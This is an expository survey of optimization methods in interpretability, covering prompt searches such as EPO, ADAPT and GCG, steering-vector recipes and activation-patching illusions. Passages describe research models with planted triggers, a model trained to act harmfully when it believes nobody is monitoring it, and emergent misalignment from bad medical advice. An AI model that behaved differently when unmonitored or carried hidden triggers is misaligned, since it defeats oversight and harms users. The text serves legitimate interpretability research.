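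Separate runs are better evidence, and their results can differ a lot. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on another neuron, each time from different random tokens. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Above an activation of 5, nearly all the prompts contained phrases such as "for example" or "i.e.", including misspellings such as "exmaple". Below 5, many other kinds of prompt activated the neuron too. A single run that reached only 2.4 could have missed the neuron's most obvious pattern.

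EPO also found combinations that are rare in ordinary text, such as "ie example, if". At a typical level of fluency, its prompts activated this neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But for random directions in the model's activation space, EPO beat a search through 100 million tokens only when its prompts could be arbitrarily strange. When their cross-entropy was limited, the dataset search did slightly better.

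### Where the search starts

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, puts more effort into finding a good starting point. It builds prompts up from single tokens by adding words the language model considers likely, and keeps the versions that activate the unit most. It then improves these by swapping tokens, choosing some replacements by gradient ranking and drawing others from the model's own predictions. It evolves three groups of prompts separately so that they don't all become variations of one prompt.

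One study compared ADAPT with three other searches on 486 sparse autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. One of the three was BEAST, which only adds likely words to the end of a prompt and doesn't use gradients.

| Other search | Features on which ADAPT reached a higher activation |
|---|---|
| GCG | 70.4% |
| EPO | 78.6% |
| BEAST | 84.0% |

This comparison counts only activation, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because it spread its effort over different levels of fluency, while GCG got six independent attempts and only the best counted. The contrast between GCG and BEAST is more revealing. GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones, so a feature that seems almost impossible to activate with one search may be easy to activate with the other.

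To test how the starting prompt affects results, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 features, most of them difficult, from two fixed prompts, one generated by a language model and the other made of random tokens. The generated text led to a higher activation in 62 per cent of cases. They had chosen the prompts with the best and worst average results of six tested earlier, so two arbitrary starting prompts might differ less. Chance also affected the results, with repeated runs from the same prompt typically differing by up to 20 per cent of the feature's highest dataset activation.

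They also tested whether a fluency penalty keeps the search out of poor local maxima or makes the results easier to interpret. When they added the penalty to GCG, higher values of λ only lowered the activations. To test interpretability, three raters, one of them an author, rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. A penalty with λ = 1 made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations received better ratings (the correlation was 0.65 for plain GCG), and ADAPT's prompts were rated highest.

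These ratings measure both clarity and agreement with a dataset search. The raters saw each feature's top dataset examples and a written explanation. Only a prompt that closely matched the examples could score 5, so a prompt that correctly revealed something missing from the dataset would have scored lower. ADAPT's good ratings also don't show that fluency is unimportant, because ADAPT builds its starting prompts from likely words and applies a fluency penalty later in the search.

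### When the objective allows a shortcut

Fluency matters more when researchers want to know which realistic changes to a text would alter a model's behaviour. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tests for such searches. In 205, the search must activate a sparse autoencoder feature. In 500, it must rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later. The other ten use models with a planted trigger. One such model answers science questions wrongly if the word "flower" appears. In these tests, researchers specify the behaviour and the search has to find the trigger.

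A result counts only if its mean cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, because very low values often indicate repetition and very high values often indicate gibberish. On a sample of texts, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements of fluency.

In one story, experts find a politician's healthcare plan either "rash" or "sound". The search had to make "rash" more likely, presumably by suggesting that the politician had been careless. EPO instead produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which raised the probability of "rash" in its medical sense. It had found a real property of the model, but the objective measured only the probability of the word, regardless of its meaning.

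Changing one token at a time can also prevent a search from reaching fluent text. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may ruin it, even if replacing both would improve the prompt. Graham and colleagues therefore tried two ways of making larger changes. In one, a language model regularly rewrites the current prompts, and EPO continues from the rewritten versions. In the other, the search keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and a second model fills in new text around them. Both gave a better balance of fluency and effect than EPO alone. However, the language model's tendencies also shape the resulting text, so fluent wording around the important tokens is not evidence about the unit.

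### Unreadable prompts with readable twins

A search can also look for a prompt that has the same effect as a known one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, generated 100 responses d₁, …, d₁₀₀ to an ordinary prompt p* and searched for the prompt p that maximises

Σ log P(dᵢ | p)

Maximizing this sum minimizes an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prompts' responses, because the rest of the divergence does not depend on p.

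For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search on the chat model Vicuna returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7 from the original. For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the responses and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. It suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4.

The starting point mattered here too. Over 100 prompts, GCG came closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion did in 54 per cent of cases when it started from arbitrary tokens, and in 92 per cent when it started from that suggestion. Some of the readable words in a twin found the second way may therefore be left over from GPT-4's suggestion.

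The original prompt is readable and always has a divergence of zero. The garbled twins therefore show only that very different prompts can have similar effects and that GCG tends to find the unreadable ones, not that the model responds better to gibberish. A fluency penalty made the twins more readable but usually less accurate. Limiting the search to tokens from common English text removed many of the strange characters without measurably worse results, so those characters were mostly a result of which tokens the search could use.

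Melamed and colleagues tested in three ways whether the twins have a structure of their own. In one test, they replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, expecting many of the odd fragments to be irrelevant. Instead, the replacements generally changed the responses to the twins more than the responses to the originals. The fragments therefore affect the output, but this doesn't show that they have a meaning, because a token might matter only by offsetting the effect of its neighbour.

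The effect of shuffling the tokens depended on the model. For Pythia models, the original prompt was more sensitive to order than its twin in every case, which suggests that these twins work more like a collection of words than a sentence. Vicuna showed no clear difference, and for Mistral the twins were more sensitive in about three quarters of cases.

Melamed and colleagues also gave the Vicuna twins to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original prompt. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 per cent of responses from Gemini Pro, 62 per cent from GPT-4 and 36 per cent from Claude 3 Haiku. The twins therefore rely on something these models share. In many cases this may be the twins' readable words, since "aerate soil" is probably enough to get a relevant answer.

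In the *ADAPT* ratings, GCG prompts that activated a single feature more strongly than the best dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable, even without a fluency penalty. The connection between activation and readability was less clear for weaker prompts. An unreadable prompt with a low activation may therefore come from a failed search and provide little evidence about what the feature detects.

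### Prompts that a user might write

For someone who wants to know how a model will behave in use, a prompt's effect matters only in combination with how likely it is to occur. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | prompt) × P(prompt)

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives an objective of the same form as EPO's, with the log probability of the behaviour as f and λ equal to the number of tokens. But EPO looks for the best prompt at each λ, while Bayes' rule describes a distribution over prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues train a separate model, the investigator, to approximate this distribution. Given a target behaviour, the investigator writes varied prompts that might produce it, without starting a new search each time.

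Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has extended this approach to very rare behaviours. A summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes agents that learn to write realistic prompts, and a "propensity bound" on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written criterion. A Transluce researcher explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that rare behaviours give the agents very little reward to learn from. The lab therefore samples from a separate proposal model, which makes the reward smoother and gives a mathematical lower bound.

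A standard inequality shows how a search can provide such a bound. Let p(x) be the probability that a user writes prompt x, and a(x) the probability that the model then shows the behaviour. The overall rate A is the average of a(x) over users' prompts. If a search draws its prompts from another distribution q, then

log A ≥ E_q[log a(x)] − KL(q‖p)

This holds because A is also the average of a(x)p(x)/q(x) over prompts from q, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

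Suppose that one in 10,000 user prompts is of a certain kind, and that the model shows the behaviour in response to half of these. If a search produces exactly this kind of prompt, in the same proportions as users do, we can conclude that at least one in 20,000 user prompts triggers the behaviour. A garbled prompt that always triggers the behaviour, but that users write only once in 10³⁰ prompts, gives a lower bound of just one in 10³⁰.

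Each search gives a lower bound on the same rate, so different bounds don't contradict one another, and the highest is the most informative. A low bound doesn't show that a behaviour is rare, since the search may have missed the prompts that cause it. The bound also depends on p, and a language model used in place of real users may not accurately represent what they write.

Even a realistic prompt contains details that have nothing to do with the behaviour. In the same talk, the researcher describes preliminary work in which Transluce varies individual features of the prompts its agents find, to measure how much each feature matters.

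## Why do different searches return different steering vectors?

Different searches return different steering vectors because they maximise different quantities and because many vectors can have nearly the same effect on what a model writes. The data, the permitted vector length, the layers and the penalties determine which of these vectors a search returns.

### The main recipes

The most common recipe, difference of means, requires two sets of texts: D₊, in which every text shows some behaviour, and D₋, in which none does. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, write it as

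v = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(p)

where a(p) contains the activations of a chosen layer on text p, the first sum runs over D₊ and the second over D₋. If there are no matched counterexamples, a common shortcut is to subtract the average over the whole dataset. The dataset includes D₊, so this gives a shorter vector than subtracting the average of the remaining texts, but the direction is the same.

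This recipe solves an optimization problem, although it doesn't use gradient ascent. The vector v is the direction in activation space along which the averages of the two sets are farthest apart.

A second recipe starts from pairs of texts. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, the researcher subtracts the activations within each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences. This is the direction w, of length 1, along which the differences vary most:

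maximise Σ (w · (δᵢ − δ̄))²

Here δᵢ is the difference for pair i and δ̄ is the average difference. Suppose three pairs differ by (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −2). The difference of means is (1, 0), because every pair differs by 1 in the first entry. The first principal component is (0, 1), because only the second entry varies. The two methods return perpendicular vectors from the same data. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to choose between steering along (0, 1) and (0, −1).

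Gradient ascent on a target text is a third option. The researcher picks a prompt x and a text y, adds v to the activations of one layer, and maximises

log P(y | x, v) with ‖v‖ ≤ R

where R is the greatest permitted length. The search for vectors that reproduce a given sentence, described at the start, is of this kind.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, do without a target. They add v at an early layer and look for the vector that changes a later layer most:

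maximise Σ ‖hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)‖ᵖ with ‖v‖ = R

In this simplified form of the objective, hₜ(v) contains the later layer's activations at token t, and a larger p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. The objective doesn't specify a behaviour, so the researcher has to read the steered text to find out what each vector does.

These recipes can return different vectors even when they all work. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂. In formal texts, a₁ is higher by 1 on average, while a₂ is nearly the same in all texts. Later layers compute a formality score, a₁ + 10a₂, which determines how formal the output will be. The difference of means is (1, 0), and adding it raises the score by 1. Gradient ascent on the score moves along (1, 10), and adding a vector of length 0.1 in that direction also raises the score by 1. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.1, because the difference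 of means depends only on how activations differ between texts, while the gradient depends only on how sensitive the later layers are to each activation.

### Length, layers and orthogonality

If the later layers were linear, changing the length R of Mack and Turner's vector would not change its direction. In a real network, it can. Suppose that adding (v₁, v₂) at the early layer changes two activations at the later layer by 2v₁ and v₂². With R = 1, the vector that produces the largest change is (1, 0), and the change has size 2. With R = 3, it is the perpendicular vector (0, 3), which produces a change of size 9, compared with 6 for (3, 0).

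In most of their examples, Mack and Turner found an intermediate vector length R that gave varied but fluent text. They had worried that a small R would do nothing meaningful and a large one would produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length typically only made the model rephrase its usual answer, so the vectors found by the search have an unusually large effect for their length.

*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a small replication, varied R for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found that values of about 0.7 to 0.75 worked best. The share of comprehensible text, as judged by another language model, began to fall above 0.55, and above about 0.9 most of the output was nonsense. The researchers first picked a value by eye, then found that a diversity score peaked near the same value. However, this score was the average similarity between completions from different vectors, so it rises as the completions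 become less diverse, which makes the agreement hard to interpret.

R also can't be carried over from one model to another, because it is measured in the units of each model's activations. A vector of length 7 worked well in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, but the same length would have produced nonsense in the Llama model, which is roughly similar in size.

The choice of layers rests partly on a guess about how language models work. Mack and Turner suspect that early layers compute basic meanings, middle layers form a plan for the text, and the last layers determine the wording. They therefore add the vector in an early layer and measure its effect in a later one. If they are right, measuring the effect in the last layers would favour vectors that change the wording over those that change the plan. The Llama replication added vectors about a quarter of the way through the network and measured the change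 at about three quarters.

Starting the search from different random points can produce different vectors, and a researcher may want many of them. To avoid finding the same one repeatedly, Mack and Turner sometimes require each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. They found this useful for getting varied behaviour, especially in larger models, although most of the 32 vectors from one such run on Qwen-14B-Chat only made the model rephrase its usual answer.

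Vectors that are orthogonal at the early layer can still have similar effects. Two orthogonal vectors from that run affected the text in similar ways, and the changes they caused at the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the end of the prompt. Requiring the changes at the later layer to differ might therefore produce more varied effects.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

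Another experiment in 2024 used the orthogonality rule for the opposite purpose, to find vectors that all do the same thing. It started from a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. Mack and Turner's method had produced this vector, which acts at layer 8. The search for further vectors worked as follows:

1. Adjust a new vector so that the average activations at layer 16, on one prompt, come as close as possible to those that the original vector produces.
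2. After each step, remove any part of the new vector that lies along the original or along any vector found earlier.
3. Store the result and start again.

Layer 8 has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors there can be mutually orthogonal. More than 800 of the orthogonal vectors the search returned made the model write code, mostly in Python and occasionally in other languages such as JavaScript. They had the same effect on other prompts. With each of about the first 700, the model's next-token predictions on the training prompt were almost the same as with the original vector. By about the thousandth, most vectors no longer made the model write code.

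The new vectors were much longer than the original, at around 20, because the search did not limit their length. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, those vectors no longer changed the model's usual answer. The count of 800 therefore applies to a search that allows long vectors, and nobody has reported how many a search limited to length 7 would find.

One might suppose that the model has a single direction for code, d, and that every vector with a large enough component along d works. Geometry limits how many orthogonal vectors can do this. If d has length 1, the squared cosines between d and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. For n vectors of length 20, each with a component of at least t along d, this gives

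n(t/20)² ≤ 1, so n ≤ (20/t)²

If the original vector points straight along d and its full length is necessary, then t = 7 and there is room for only 8 vectors. For 800 vectors, t can be at most 0.71, which is possible if the original vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with d. In that case, a vector shortened from 20 to 7 would have a component of about 0.25 along d, which might be too small to work.

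Averaging the vectors tests this explanation further. The average's component along d is the average of the individual components, so if only that component mattered, the average should work about as well as the individual vectors. But the average of the first two vectors produced code only sometimes, and the averages of the first three and the first 20 produced none. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is 14 for two vectors, 12 for three and 4.5 for 20. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, they produced code again. A vector's total length therefore seems to matter as well as its component along any one direction, so the simplest version of the explanation is wrong.

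Commenters on the experiment pointed out that the layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. One of them steered the model with different code vectors on a new prompt and found that the resulting activations at layer 16 were nearly parallel, while those for random vectors were not. The search had trained the vectors to match at layer 16, so this mainly confirms that the match extends beyond the training prompt. Calling the vectors "800 different ways to write code" would be misleading, since their differences largely disappear within eight layers.

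It is still unclear why so many different vectors work. The model may represent a common activity such as coding in several redundant ways, or the long vectors may act like adversarial perturbations and push the model into states that no prompt can reach. A search that starts from a difference-of-means vector for code would help tell these explanations apart. If that vector captures one true direction, excluding it should leave far fewer vectors that work.

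### When is a steering vector identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector. They call a vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from its own multiples, gives the same outputs for every prompt at every strength. The code vectors do not meet this demanding standard of equivalence, because the original works at length 7 and the others the researcher tested do not.

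Their proof uses a linear approximation. Let J(x) be the matrix of rates at which the model's raw score for each possible next token changes with each activation, given prompt x. Adding αv to the activations then changes the scores by about

αJ(x)v

If J(x)v₀ = 0, the vector v₀ is a null direction for that prompt, and v + v₀ has the same effect as v.

The definition, however, requires the same outputs for every prompt. Suppose a layer has two activations, where only the first affects the output on prompt A and only the second affects the output on prompt B. Each prompt has a null direction, but no nonzero vector is null for both. The proof assumes that all prompts share a null space, but doesn't show that one exists.

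Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by measuring how activations vary across 200 prompts. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found appreciable variation in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 points can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 3,897 would have shown no variation regardless of the model. A direction in which activations hardly vary may also still have a large effect on the output, like a₂ in the formality example. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect on the output.

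In their main experiment, they made difference-of-means vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in the Llama model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They then added a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to each and compared the text each model produced with the original and altered vectors. Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They count values below 0.2 as negligible.

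Whether this is surprising depends on the length of the original vector, which the paper does not give. If the original vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees (a cosine of 0.995), so we would expect similar behaviour even if every direction mattered. If it has length 1, the same addition turns it by 45 degrees, and similar behaviour is more surprising.

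A second test used perturbations as long as the steering vector, and these did change the output. In Qwen, they moved the next-token scores by distances of 41 to 118, depending on the trait, while steering had moved them by 44 to 113. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that adding the perturbation moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so it moves the activations √2 times as far. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, as one would expect if its steering vectors affect the output more than random vectors do.

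Other results in the paper also fit poorly with equivalence. The effect size averaged across 50 random directions exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. It reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness when the researchers compared different kinds of prompt, and they attribute these high values to noisy classifiers.

The cosines between the difference-of-means vectors and first principal components ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d between their scores stayed below 0.27. The tables include no results for an unsteered model, and two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores. This matters most for sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54. Similar scores from partly opposed vectors would be remarkable if both vectors had strong effects, but weak effects would be a simpler explanation.

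If a researcher measures only one trait, and a small vector v changes its score by g·v, where g is the score's gradient, then every small vector with the same value of g·v works equally well. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, v can still vary in 4,095 of them. Measuring more behaviours or prompts can rule out some of these vectors, but how far this narrows the choice has to be tested empirically.

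### Comparing recipes on the same task

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) directly compared recipes for steering vectors in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C. They tried to steer the models to mention the cue more often in their written reasoning.

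The steering vectors came from four methods. The first took the difference of means between the model's own responses that mentioned the cue and those that did not, and the second used responses written from templates. The other two used gradient descent on target texts, one with targets that mentioned the particular cue and the other with a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem.

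On MMLU, a collection of questions on many subjects, all four vectors raised the share of responses from Gemma-3 12B that mentioned the cue by 0.24 to 0.28. The directions were much less alike:

| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two differences of means | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| The two optimized vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| One of each kind, largest absolute cosine | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

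Two random directions in these models typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the optimized vectors had almost nothing in common with the differences of means. In Gemma-3 12B, the choice between averaging and optimizing affected the direction more than the choice of texts did.

However, these cosines come from a different setting than the large effects, which were on MMLU with vectors applied at layer 10. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues computed the cosines at layer 15 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the difference-of-means vector raised the share by only 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.09. The orthogonal vectors may well have similar large effects on MMLU, but the published figures do not establish this for any one pair. The smaller models add little evidence because, in most settings, steering hardly changed how often they mentioned the cue.

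The optimized vectors also came from short searches of at most 20 steps. Each vector started at length 1 and could grow to at most 5. If the starting vectors were random, whatever remained of them after optimization would pull the cosine with any other vector towards zero. Before steering, the researchers rescaled every vector to the same length, usually 5, so a vector's length during steering could differ from its length at the end of the search.

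The paper does not report a test with random vectors, which would show how much of the effect depends on direction. Some results suggest that direction matters. On MMLU, the difference-of-means vector made 29 per cent of responses newly mention the cue, while only 3 per cent stopped mentioning it. Other results make this less certain. The effect was about the same at lengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and vectors made for one cue or dataset worked about as well on another as vectors made specifically for that one. This could mean the vectors all make the model more likely to mention cues in general, or that many disturbances of this size have a similar effect.

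Even when the method is fixed, the steering vector depends on how the training prompts are worded. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made difference-of-means vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors had distinct directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

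### Vectors from a single example

A difference of means averages over many texts, so features specific to one text mostly cancel out. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (2025), Dunefsky describes joint work with Arman Cohan in which they optimize a steering vector on only one prompt. The vector is optimized to raise the probability of a target text, lower it, or raise the probability of one text while lowering that of another.

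They tried this on a model that another group had trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. They optimized each vector on a single prompt for which the model chose well. Adding the best vector reversed 93.4 per cent of the model's good choices on test prompts, and subtracting it reversed 83.4 per cent of the harmful ones. A vector optimized on one example can therefore have a broad effect.

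But the vectors' effectiveness varied with the training example. A vector counts as successful if it raises the target's probability on that one prompt, even if the effect depends on the prompt's wording. Dunefsky reports that checking the output on a few other prompts usually shows whether a vector will work. Choosing a vector this way makes those prompts part of the search.

The objective can also miss the behaviour of interest. When Dunefsky and Cohan began Gemma-2-2B-it's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein was best known as a musician, the model typically continued with "Just kidding!" and corrected itself. Steering with an optimized vector removed such phrases from all its answers, but the model still switched to the correct information, now without warning. Steering with a difference-of-means vector had the same result.

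### A penalty that selects a narrow solution

Sometimes researchers can explain why an optimizer finds one vector rather than another. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions unrelated to medicine.

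They wanted a solution that affected only medical advice. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not produce one. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less than that it learned neither behaviour well. They then changed the objective to

minimise L(v) + λ KL

where L(v) is the loss on the bad medical advice, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models' predictions on other subjects. With a large λ, they obtained models that gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

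They did this for a single steering vector and for two kinds of adapter (small trainable changes to a weight matrix). In each case the narrow and general solutions have the same form and act at the same layer, so the optimizer could reach either one, and the penalty determined which it returned. A constant vector can have an effect limited to medicine because later layers combine it with each prompt's activations.

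Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each solution to a range of lengths. The general one reached a lower loss on the medical examples, and did so at a smaller length.
- **Stability.** They mixed each solution x with orthogonal noise y, using √(1 − ε²)x + εy. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε increased.
- **Continued training.** They removed the penalty and went on training from the narrow solution. It turned back into the general one.

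The lower loss is partly expected, because the narrow solution had to satisfy an additional requirement. The comparison of lengths, like any other, depends on the choice of coordinates. The third result is more informative because it shows that the narrow solution is not a stable stopping point without the penalty, so a researcher who never added the penalty would be unlikely to find it.

It is less obvious why a general tendency to misbehave should fit medical examples better than a narrow one. One hypothesis in the discussion of these results is that a narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and that occasional failures to do so greatly increase the training loss. Suppose the general solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, while the narrow one gives it 0.9 on 98 per cent of the examples but only 0.001 on the 2 per cent that it doesn't recognise as medical.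 The average loss, −log P, is then 0.22 for the general solution and 0.24 for the narrow one, even though the narrow one does better on nearly every example. The researchers had not yet tested whether this happens in their models.

The layer and the number of training examples also affected which solution appeared. General misalignment was easiest to produce in the middle of the network, at layers 20 to 28 of 48. Training an adapter without any penalty at layer 29, 30 or 31 sometimes gave a narrow solution, though a weak one. Training repeatedly on very few examples, about four for the smallest adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one, could also keep the effect narrow. Models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

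## Can a search inside the network find a mechanism the model does not use?

Yes, an optimizer can find a direction in activation space that controls the output when a researcher intervenes on it, even if the model does not use that direction on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about how common this is and whether it counts as an error.

These searches try to find where a model stores a piece of information. Their basic tool is activation patching. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling the city.

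Researchers can also patch a single direction v of length 1:

patched activations = a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

Here a contains the activations for the current input, and a′ contains those for the other input. Only the part of a that lies along v changes. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses gradient descent to find a v such that patching along it changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

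### A direction made of two useless parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how such a search can mislead. For an input z, the network's three activations (x₁, x₂, x₃) are (z, 0, z), and its output is 2x₂ + x₃, which equals z. Since x₁ never affects the output and x₂ is zero for every input, the network passes z along through x₃. The table shows the effect of patching from z = −1 into z = 1.

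| Direction v | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Patching x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the output, but patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 flips it. The two inputs' activations differ by (−2, 0, −2), which has a component of −√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (−1, −1, 0). The difference in x₁ determines the size of the patch, and the resulting change in x₂ alters the output. Makelov and colleagues call the x₁ direction "causally disconnected" and the x₂ direction "dormant".

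Checking whether the patched activations could occur naturally would not single out the misleading direction. Patching that direction gives (0, −1, 1), and patching x₃, the activation the network uses, gives (1, 0, −1). The network never produces either one on its own.

The output alone does not determine the direction. Patching along v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) changes the output by (v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) times the change in z. This factor equals 1 along a curve of directions, including the last three in the table. A search for the largest change instead of the right one returns roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which uses all three activations and pushes the output to −3.16.

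### The same effect in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small can identify who receives something. If a sentence begins with Mary and John going shopping and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the main mechanism. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, write a signal into the residual stream in layers 7 and 8. The signal indicates whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two names mentioned. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name.

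Each layer also contains an MLP, which processes every token separately. The MLP in layer 8 lies on the path between these heads but contributes almost nothing to the task. It computes 3,072 activations, and a matrix maps them to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. These null directions are the same for every prompt, a property that Venkatesh and Kurapath had to assume in their argument about steering vectors.

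Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the gap between the two names' raw scores each patch closed. At 100 per cent, the two names score equally on average, and above that, the wrong name tends to score higher.

| What they patched | Gap closed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
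| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the MLP direction closes nearly half the gap, but patching the whole MLP slightly widens it. Removing the direction's null part, which can't change anything by itself, also eliminates most of the effect. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test names, objects and templates differed from those in the training sentences.

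The residual stream direction passes both checks. No part of the residual stream is null for every later component, so the "null part" here is the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream because, at a given token, the signal from every earlier component must pass through it. The signal can bypass an MLP, so a patch there can add a second route beside the one the model uses.

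They expect most MLPs on such a path to contain a misleading direction, since it can be built from just two other directions. The first can write the signal into the residual stream, and it exists because the output matrix can produce any vector there. The second is a null direction along which the activations differ between the two kinds of sentence. The activations will usually differ in this way because the MLP reads a residual stream that already contains the signal. Neither direction requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a misleading direction with an even stronger effect. The existence of such a direction is therefore not model-sensitive, at least with respect to this MLP's weights.

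Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the null part of that direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP had little effect. They also showed that a popular fact-editing method, which makes a simple change to an MLP's output matrix, is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

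### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, who include developers of DAS, regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. One of their arguments is that the tiny network has more than one correct description. If we replace x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the output becomes

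z − z + z

The first term comes from the sum, the second from the difference, and the third from x₃. Patching the sum replaces only the first term, so the output becomes the new value of z. In these coordinates, the "illusory" direction carries the input to the output just as x₃ does, although another term normally cancels its contribution.

Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network. For GPT-2, they argue that the MLP more likely plays no part than contains a real pair of cancelling signals. It would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components contained such a pair, and the random weights show that the direction can exist without any learned mechanism. These points make a real pair less plausible but don't rule it out, since some whole components of language models do partly cancel one another.

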